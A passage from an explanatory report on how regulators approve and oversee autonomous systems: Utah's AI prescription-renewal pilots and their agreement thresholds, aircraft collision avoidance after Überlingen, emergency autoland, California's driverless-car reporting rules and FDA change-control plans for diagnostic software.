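Doctronic's contract lists agreement between doctors and the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The office decides whether the company may move to the next phase. Originally, all medicines would have left the first phase together after 250 prescriptions. The office now lets each group of medicines advance separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

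Legion's terms are stricter. A fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, the office's parent agency, lists the required agreement rates and the excluded drugs, which include benzodiazepines and antipsychotics as well as controlled substances. The software must also hand the case to a person when it meets a "hard stop", such as suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

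Nolla's software has a harder job because no clinician has already prescribed the medicine. The patient scans her face and fills in her medical history, and the software grades the acne and picks a treatment from eight creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that two doctors review each prescription in the first phase. To advance, Nolla needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed hard stops, which include severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and an age under 18. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription.

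### What 250 cases can show

If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3/250, or 1.2%, which is about one renewal in 83. Finding none in the second phase of 1,000 cases would lower the bound to 0.3%. For Nolla's first 100 patients, a review that found no serious errors could only rule out a rate above 3%.

Legion's first threshold, an agreement rate above 98%, allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. With four, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Software that doctors would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing this test, compared with 89% for software with a long-run agreement rate of 99%. The second test is more informative because it allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, which gives an upper bound of 1.6%. But during that test, doctors review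 each prescription only after the pharmacy has received it.

Nolla's rule on hard stops tests few cases, although it sounds absolute. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the software, and it stops for all 10. Its true miss rate could still be 26%. After 500 patients, with 50 such cases and no misses, the rate could still be 6%. A regulator could learn more, without putting anyone at risk, by testing the software on several hundred invented patients who all meet a stopping condition.

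Doctronic's new way of counting is safer than the original one, but it doesn't ensure that doctors review every medicine in a group. The contract sorts the medicines into broad classes, and the office may be using these as its groups. The cardiovascular class contains at least 35 products, including statins, diuretics and drugs for heart rhythm. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly over them, each product would have only about seven reviewed cases. But a few popular medicines will probably make up most of the 250, so a rarely requested one could lose its prior review before a doctor has checked any of its renewals.

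Counting prescriptions is also less useful than counting patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If the software misses one patient's kidney disease, it may get all three renewals wrong. So 250 prescriptions from 100 people provide less information than the formula assumes.

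Reviewers in the final phase can detect a frequent problem but would be slow to find a rare one. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is seriously wrong. A 10% sample would take ten months on average to include such a case, and a 5% sample would take 20 months, which is longer than the contract's first term. Fierce Healthcare also described the second phase as a 10% sample, but the contract requires doctors to review every case. If they reviewed only 100 of the 1,000 and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

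### Errors that an agreement rate hides

Those bounds assume that doctors recognise an error when they see one. An agreement rate does not test this, and it can rise as the reviewing gets worse. Suppose the software approves 1,000 renewals and 20 of them are unsafe. If careful reviewers catch 16 of the 20, the agreement rate is 98.4%. If reviewers trust the software and catch only four, the rate is 99.6%. Both rates pass Legion's first threshold, but only the 99.6% rate passes the second.

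Reviewers have reasons to defer to the software. They work for the company in Doctronic's case, most of the renewals they see are fine, and nothing in the contract requires them to decide before they see the software's answer. A regulator could measure this deference by having some doctors judge cases without seeing the recommendation, or by mixing in cases already known to be unsafe and counting how many the reviewers catch.

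Even an independent and attentive doctor can miss the same risks as the software if she sees only the information it collected. If a patient does not know that her kidney function has declined, or that she is pregnant, the doctor and the software would both approve the renewal. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by giving its expert readers wider and better photographs than the software had. An equivalent test of renewals would give the reviewing doctor the patient's full medical record and recent laboratory results.

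Some harms appear only after the review. A diuretic can slowly lower a patient's sodium, and months of prednisone can thin bones. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but a hospitalized patient may not think to inform the website that renewed her prescription. Counting such harms properly would require following patients through hospital and pharmacy records and comparing them with patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

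The rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether a doctor wanted a routine blood test or spotted a dangerous interaction. Utah has partly addressed this by having Doctronic rate the risk to the patient on a published scale whenever a doctor disagrees with its software. After about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the reported disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. That is encouraging, but doctors were still approving every renewal and could stop a dangerous one, so the safety record reflects their checks as well as the software's performance.

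### Doctronic's evidence before and after launch

Before the launch, Doctronic relied mainly on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits whose authors included both of the company's founders. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Utah officials said the study informed their decision to proceed, according to Medical Economics (2026).

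The two percentages are hard to reconcile unless the study judged treatment plans fairly loosely. The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases but the plans in only four, so at least 91 plans counted as matching despite different diagnoses. This may be reasonable in urgent care, where several minor infections call for the same rest and fluids. But it is weak evidence about renewals, because renewing a blood pressure drug involves checking whether months of treatment have affected the patient's kidneys and whether the drug still suits them, rather than working out what is wrong that day.

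Doctronic scored lower on the actual task. In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of these escalations overcautious. For every 100 requests, the results were roughly as follows.

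| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Escalate (28) | 19 | 9 (thought it overcautious) |

Doctors therefore agreed with about 85 of the 100 decisions. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because most renewal requests are routine. If doctors would have renewed the nine overcautious cases, a program that approved everything would have matched them in about 75 of 100. The software did better, so its questions seem to identify many of the patients who need a doctor. These figures are quite uncertain, however. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and if it contained 250 requests, the interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%.

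The first doctor didn't approve 9% of the recommended renewals because the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The company passed these cases to a second doctor, who thought the renewal appropriate in most of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors endorsed 97% of the recommended renewals.

That figure could only go up, because the second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned. Someone who re-examined the other 91% would probably have questioned a few of those too. The second doctors upheld about a third of the requests for more information, a much higher share than the 9% of cases the first doctors had questioned. This suggests that many of the doubts reflected something about the patient, not just one doctor's habits.

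Doctronic's original contract sets no threshold, so Doctronic neither passes nor fails under it with either figure. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% standard with 97% but not with 91%, and would miss Legion's 98% standard with both. A contract that sets a threshold therefore also needs to define agreement, including whether a doctor who asks for a blood test has agreed. In the second phase, all the renewals that first reviewers questioned would go straight to the pharmacy.

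In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair defence of the 91%, since no software can agree with every doctor if the doctors disagree among themselves. But it makes Legion's thresholds look odd, because if two doctors agree on only about nine renewals in ten, software that matches a typical doctor would almost never reach 98%. Legion's shorter list of medicines may produce fewer disagreements, or its reviewers may count fewer things as disagreement.

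Doctronic wants to reduce the overcautious escalations. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. The office had already said in its May data sheet that caution was welcome in a new system and that it was in no rush to reduce that caution. If Doctronic does retune the software, the cases already reviewed will have come from a more cautious version than the one patients use.

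The company told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The office must approve the move, and no report up to early November 2026 shows that it has done so. The first term of the contract ended in October, and the FAQ late that month still described any continuation as the office's decision.

### The medical board's demand for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after the software was live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new interactions. Without this, patients may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.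 At a meeting in March, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said he feared nothing would happen until there were deaths, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The state also objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting. It invited members to review the agreement rates and escalations with the office.

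This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but the board's main objection was to what comes after it. If each renewal needs a clinician's judgment, 250 renewals without an error don't remove that need. The state's answer to this objection is that the software asks the same questions a doctor would, and perhaps more. Many doctors approve renewals from a queue without speaking to the patient, so comparing the software with a careful reassessment may assume better care than patients usually get. Neither side had measured how often ordinary renewals go wrong, so nobody can say whether a 1% error rate would be better or worse than the present system.

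Other critics also focused on the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the pilot should stop until the state redesigned it, partly because he expected its data to be too poor to support any conclusions.

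Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, was more measured. Her article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the initial review by doctors and the escalation rules. But she found little evidence of how well the system worked before launch, and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. She also questioned who would answer for errors, since Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. (The company says it carries malpractice insurance that covers the software.) Even if the software never made a mistake, she was concerned that patients could miss useful visits. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in, and may then find an unrelated problem or offer overdue preventive care.

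The state has since acted on several of these points. It published the results in May, commissioned an independent check of the data, and set up a working group with the board. The state lists Mello among its healthcare AI advisers.

### Medical records and the drugs removed

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected from the pharmacy, but not the patient's blood pressure, kidney function or whether a hospital has stopped a drug. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's medical record as well. The three options were to require either the record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, to recommend both and ask patients who declined for their reasons, or to change nothing.

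The office recommended the second option. It argued that urgent-care clinics and telehealth companies often prescribe without a full record, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from their own records. A strict rule could exclude people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links missed medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year, although the pilot had not yet shown that it helped anyone take their medicines more regularly.

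These comparisons are weaker than they appear, as the memorandum partly admits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. A pharmacist's emergency refill normally lasts 30 days, while Doctronic can renew for 90. The office also acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. The strict option would have excluded fewer people than the 22% suggests, because anyone without a record could have taken the free appointment instead.

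The office argued mainly that the list of medicines already left out the drugs for which records matter most. Yet the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the same memorandum names kidney and thyroid tests as useful parts of a full record. The office also proposed new laboratory checks for several drugs still on the list. Patients renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, would answer questions about bleeding each time, have current test results on file and see a doctor at about day 90. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The software could no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself.

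Flecainide and butalbital have been removed altogether. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, can cause dependence. The FAQ lists these removals and the new way of counting as the changes to Doctronic's contract. The state's slides for the board also mention better access to records, which suggests the state adopted at least part of the memorandum's advice.

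Outside clinicians had reviewed the list, and both drugs were on it when the pilot began. The objections to flecainide came from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, whom the state had not consulted beforehand. This is fairly strong evidence that meeting with the boards earlier would have made the pilot safer. The problem could have shown up in an agreement rate only if a patient on flecainide had asked for a renewal.

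### The October pilots and outside evaluators

Utah announced Nolla's pilot and two others on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, starting with about 148 medicines grouped by risk. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to diagnose pelvic floor problems in women and draft exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first. Both companies need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight.

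The state handled these applications differently from Doctronic's. Nolla met the medical board before it received approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews, according to HealthDay (2026). This outside oversight removes one weakness of the Doctronic design, in which only the company's own doctors produced the agreement rate. The choice of acne also limits the harm, because the most likely side effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling, although a patient's treatment could be delayed if the software mistook another skin disease for acne. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, still objected that AI should not practise medicine on its own and doubted that it could meet the standards expected of doctors.

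Utah also named outside evaluators, including the Coalition for Health AI, Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center, Clarion AI Partners, Glacis Technologies and Empathic Health, according to FOX 13. Mark Sendak, who runs another evaluator, Vega Health, said the evaluators would assess a product's expected benefit, how it might fail, and what evidence would change a decision to approve or reject it. The state still decides which companies enter the sandbox.

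The evaluators are independent of the companies, but their independence from the state is less clear because Sendak and a Coalition for Health AI staff member also advise the state on healthcare AI. They would be most useful if they provided data that the companies have little reason to collect, such as reviews by doctors who haven't seen the software's answer, or hospital admissions among patients who use it. According to the state's slides, about 40 more proposals are waiting for review, so the standard of evidence the state accepts for the first few pilots may soon apply to many more.

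## Letting a machine's instruction outrank a person's: aircraft collision avoidance

When a collision-avoidance system tells an airline pilot to climb, that instruction outranks even an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The pilot has far less freedom than a doctor reviewing a renewal in Utah, who can refuse it whatever the software recommends.

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. At least 25,000 aircraft have it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic.

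### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS works independently of the controller's equipment. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to the closest approach, which is the main trigger for an alert.

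The first alert is "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but stay at their assigned altitude. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, although some Airbus aircraft can fly it automatically. The calculations allow the pilot five seconds to react, and the usual rate of climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute.

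If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers must choose opposite directions. An introduction to TCAS from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, explains how they do this. The first computer to detect a threat picks a direction and sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. The computers repeat these messages every second while the advisory lasts.

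### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Zurich air traffic controller responsible for them was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone system and the on-screen warning of converging aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

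The timeline below comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The BFU is Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
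| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

When TCAS issued the advisories, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left 36 seconds before the collision that killed all 71 people aboard. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them about traffic to their right, although the Boeing was to their left. He didn't know about either advisory, and he missed the Boeing crew's report.

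The controller's instruction and the TCAS advisories could each have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller had acted too late to keep the required separation, but by the time of the collision the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The software couldn't correct the conflict because it could reverse its advisories only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in altitude, and these two descended almost level with each other.

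A very similar conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months earlier. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of an advisory to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed their own advisory to descend. Abrupt last-second manoeuvres by the pilots prevented a collision but injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft.

The BFU partly blamed the Überlingen collision on contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The BFU accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final say, but argued that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In the dark, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's altitude by eye.

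### When a pilot may disregard the advisory

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, require pilots to follow advisories regardless of the controller's instructions. ICAO guidance now gives advisories precedence over those instructions. Britain has kept the European version of the rule, set out in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Pilots must respond immediately, even if the advisory conflicts with the controller's instruction, and notify the controller as soon as their workload allows. The controller may not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

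A pilot may decline to follow an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Warnings about terrain and wind shear take precedence over an advisory, according to the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*. TCAS issues no advisories close to the ground. However, the rule lists no exception to its ban on manoeuvring in the direction opposite to an advisory, which is what the Tupolev crew did.

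The United States gives pilots more discretion. FAA guidance lets a crew disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and be sure of staying clear of it, but they are then responsible for keeping the two apart. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has warned crews against relying on their eyes in this way, because the duty to respond applies in all weather.

The law gives the machine's instruction priority, but under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* the captain remains responsible for taking whatever action will best prevent a collision.

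### How ACAS X calculates its advice

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a set of rules and thresholds, so each newly discovered weakness needed another rule. A change to the reversal logic, proposed in 2004, entered the technical standard only in 2008. MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped evaluate the change with simulations designed to expose its limits.

A newer family of systems, ACAS X, uses a table of actions computed in advance. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the action taken and chance. The state, or present situation, includes the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any advisory already in force. The possible actions include issuing no advisory, "climb", "descend" and "level off". The designers assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerts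 and changes of advisory. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach to find the lowest expected cost of each state:

V(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onward.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. An alert now would cut the chance of a near collision from 2% to 0.1%. The expected penalty is 0.02 for doing nothing and 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 for alerting, so the system should alert. If the risk without an alert were only 0.5%, the expected penalty for doing nothing would be 0.005, and the system should not alert. The full calculation also includes the option of alerting a second later.

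In flight, the computer looks up the penalties for the states that fit its imprecise measurements, averages them and selects the action with the lowest average penalty. The table doesn't change in service, so regulators can examine exactly what aircraft will carry. But people choose the penalties, and a higher penalty for alerts gives crews fewer needless alarms while increasing the risk of collision.

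Because the table is fixed, researchers can also check it by mathematical proof. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities, worked out which advisories were provably safe under stated assumptions about how both aircraft move. They found states in which an earlier version of the ACAS X table gave advice that differed from these.

### The risk ratio

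Midair collisions, like road deaths, are too rare to count in a trial, so engineers build models of encounters from radar recordings and simulate each encounter with and without the system. They count near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it.

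Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without the system. With it, 150 of these still happen, and the manoeuvres cause 10 new ones. The risk ratio is

(150 + 10) / 2,000 = 0.08,

so the system prevents 92% of near collisions overall, although it puts some aircraft in danger that would otherwise have passed safely. Real studies show the same pattern. The FAA reports that near collisions with TCAS are less than 10% of the number expected without it, including some that TCAS causes.

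ICAO's technical standard sets ceilings on the ratio for an aircraft whose own pilot follows the advisory.

| The other aircraft | Highest risk ratio allowed |
|---|---|
| Has no such system | 0.18 |
| Has one, but its crew doesn't respond | 0.32 |
| Has one, and its crew responds | 0.04 |

An equipped crew that ignores its advisory can be in more danger than a crew with no system, probably because the two aircraft's computers have already coordinated opposite directions. This is the best quantitative argument for giving the advisory precedence. Following advisories matters even when the aircraft don't coordinate. If pilots in the worked example ignored one advisory in five, and those encounters stayed as risky as before, the ratio would rise from 0.08 to 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.26.

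As with simulated driving, the results are only as reliable as the model. Studies for the FAA found that 90% of conflicts needed a vertical movement of less than 300 feet, which suggested that manoeuvres would rarely disturb other traffic. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much further, and the resulting disruption led to a redesign.

The FAA also tested TCAS on scheduled flights before making it compulsory. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, while observers assessed the advisories. In 1987, it flew another 1,200 hours with pilots able to act on the advisories. These trials could show whether the advice was sensible and how often it interrupted a normal flight.

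ICAO recognised ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, in November 2022. European Commission (2025) rules now accept it as an alternative to the latest TCAS on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers.

### Why aviation could accept this precedence

A crew has no time to settle a disagreement between TCAS and a controller. At Überlingen, the pilots had 36 seconds from the advisory to the collision, and they needed some of that time to change the aircraft's path. The BFU concluded that checking with the controller after an advisory would defeat the purpose of TCAS.

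Regulators could also judge the instruction by one measurable outcome, whether the aircraft stayed apart. The doctors in Utah, by contrast, disagreed with one another about which prescriptions to renew. A pilot who overrides TCAS can't tell the other aircraft's computer about her new plan in time, so even a reasonable decision may turn her towards the other aircraft.

The machine's instruction also takes precedence only when normal separation appears to be failing, only for climbing and descending, and only until the conflict is over. Keeping the trigger this narrow took effort. In the 1960s and 1970s, the FAA and the airlines turned down earlier systems that worked in staged tests, because frequent needless alarms near busy airports would have undermined pilots' trust.

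TCAS can't prevent a collision with an aircraft it can't detect. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet, both equipped with TCAS, collided over Brazil after the jet's transponder stopped working without the crew noticing. All 154 people on the airliner died.

### Taking over from an incapacitated pilot

Emergency autoland controls the whole aircraft, but a pilot who is able to fly can switch it off. The FAA first certified Garmin's system in 2020, on the Piper M600, a small single-engine aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically, for example if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a runway based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, then lands and stops the aircraft.

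The system's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pressure loss had automatically triggered the system. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they left the system on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained fault. It landed the plane safely near Denver, after wrongly reporting in automated radio messages that the pilot was incapacitated.

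One success is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, so the case for autoland still depends mainly on its certification tests. But passengers whose pilot can't fly would almost certainly crash without it, so even an imperfect system would improve their chances. A needless activation is harder to justify, so it is important that the pilot can switch the system off.

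## After approval: monitoring, changes, suspension and liability

Autoland's certification tests could not include many real emergencies, and the other approvals have a similar limitation. Most of the evidence about an autonomous system comes from its use after approval, so the regulator must learn of failures, decide which software changes to examine, and be able to stop the system. Someone also has to compensate the people it harms.

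### What driverless car companies must report

Until 2026, California judged test fleets partly by their disengagements, which companies reported once a year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safety requires it. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), the reports were not meant for comparing companies. A car's results look worse if a cautious test driver takes over early, and better if the route is easy. The reporting requirement also applied only to test permits, so Waymo's commercial trips never appeared in the reports.

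The rules of April 2026 replaced disengagements with more specific events.

| Event | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and the test driver takes over |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves it |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
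| Crash | Any crash the company must report to NHTSA |

Monthly mileage reports let the DMV turn these counts into rates. The new duties began 120 days after the rules took effect.

The California DMV explains that companies and others asked it to require reports of system failures instead of disengagements, so that companies would not have to report routine takeovers unrelated to safety. A company must report a failure even if its simulations predict that nothing bad would have followed. But the company still decides whether a malfunction caused the takeover. If the software is running normally but does not detect a pedestrian, and the test driver brakes, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave out the kind of case a regulator would most like to see.

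Hard braking is easier to define, but the 35 mph threshold excludes most streets in San Francisco, where the usual limit is 25. The immobilisation reports are more useful in a city. They record how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same fleet had stopped within 50 metres. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes an example from December 2025, when Waymo cars stalled and blocked intersections in San Francisco during a blackout.

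### How a medical device maker learns of harm

American device makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices, where IDx-DR was designed to be used, do not.

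Suppose the software wrongly clears a woman, and two years later she loses part of her sight. Her ophthalmologist may not know that software read her earlier photographs. Her family doctor may never connect the two events and has no duty to report them. The software could therefore have a serious problem without the maker receiving any complaints.

Falling accuracy is harder still to notice, because the patients the software misses look just like those it correctly clears. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 have more than mild retinopathy. If sensitivity dropped from 87% to 77%, perhaps because of a worn camera, the number of positive results would fall from about 171 to 161. Chance alone could move that number by more than 20 in either direction, so the drop would not look unusual.

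The maker could find the problem by having experts re-read a random sample of the photographs that the software had cleared. About 1.6% of those patients would have the disease before the drop, and about 2.7% afterwards. A sample of 500 would therefore contain about 8 missed cases before the drop and 14 after, a difference that chance could easily hide. In a sample of 2,000, the difference would be clear, with about 31 missed cases before and 55 after. A small clinic would need years to collect that many patients. The maker could pool photographs from all its clinics, since they pass through its servers, but the special controls for retinal software do not require this.

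European rules require somewhat more. Makers of class IIb and class III devices, such as ChestLink and DERM, must update a safety report at least once a year using data from the device in use. A maker that never checks on patients the device has cleared will have little data to report.

### Clearing a new version with old photographs

In 2022 the FDA cleared a revised version of IDx-DR without a new trial. The main change was to the part of the software that judges whether a photograph is usable. According to Innolitics' *K213037*, Digital Diagnostics ran the new version on stored photographs from the original trial and compared its results with the old version's. Photographs and a reference diagnosis were available for 850 people.

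| | Old version (2.0) | New version (2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable result from the first photographs | 533 of 850 (62.71%) | 552 of 850 (64.94%) |
| Usable result from the final photographs | 819 of 850 (96.35%) | 809 of 850 (95.18%) |
| Sensitivity, usable results only | 173 of 198 (87.37%) | 171 of 195 (87.69%) |
| Specificity, usable results only | 556 of 621 (89.53%) | 553 of 614 (90.07%) |
| Cases found among everyone with the disease | 173 of 203 (85.22%) | 171 of 203 (84.24%) |

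The new version's sensitivity is slightly higher, but it found two fewer people with the disease. This is possible because sensitivity excludes rejected cases, and the new version rejected the photographs of three more people who had the disease. If clinics refer everyone without a result, the new version does marginally better, because 179 of the 203 reach a specialist instead of 178. If clinics lose track of those patients, it does marginally worse. The differences are tiny, and the FDA had good reason to call the two versions equivalent, but a buyer who read only the sensitivity would think the software had become better at finding disease.

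(The summary counts 203 people with the disease, while the trial paper's figures give 208. Two people's missing photographs cannot explain a gap of five.)

Rerunning stored photographs tests both versions on the same patients, so any difference in results comes from the software and not from who enrolled. It is also much cheaper than recruiting another 900 people. Digital Diagnostics added a usability test, in which people who had never used the system took adequate photographs.

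The method also has two weaknesses. First, operators in the original trial stopped taking photographs once the old version accepted them. If the new version rejects one of those photographs, there are no later ones to try, so the 95.18% probably understates how often it would give a result in a clinic. Second, a developer that keeps testing new versions on the same 850 people will gradually learn which versions suit those people, even if it never trains the software on their photographs.

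### Approving changes in advance

The application cleared in 2022 was dated September 2021, nearly nine months before clearance. That is a long wait for a company that wants to improve its software every few weeks. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker make specified updates without a new application.

In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a later update follows the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it. If the update fails or falls outside the plan, the maker cannot release it under the plan and may need a new application. The device must keep the same intended use, so a plan for retinopathy software could cover retraining on new photographs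 but not extending it to glaucoma.

IDx-DR's special controls already required a protocol for changes, but that protocol is only for determining when a change is large enough to need a new application. With a change control plan, the FDA agrees beforehand to changes that would otherwise need one.

The value of a plan depends heavily on its tests. Suppose the maker may release any version that passes an accuracy test, and a version that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries 20 such versions on independent sets of patients, the chance that at least one passes is

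1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts, or sets aside some photographs for a single final test. It should also compare every version with the one that the FDA originally authorized. If each update could instead be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower the software's sensitivity from 87% to 77% without breaking the rule.

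California regulates driving software more loosely. The California DMV requires a new deployment application for changes such as adding an area or raising the top speed, but not for a new software version. A company can therefore replace much of the code that drives its cars under the same permit, provided the cars stay within their approved limits. This lets companies fix dangerous faults quickly, but they can also introduce one through an update that no regulator has reviewed.

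### Cruise's crash and what it told regulators

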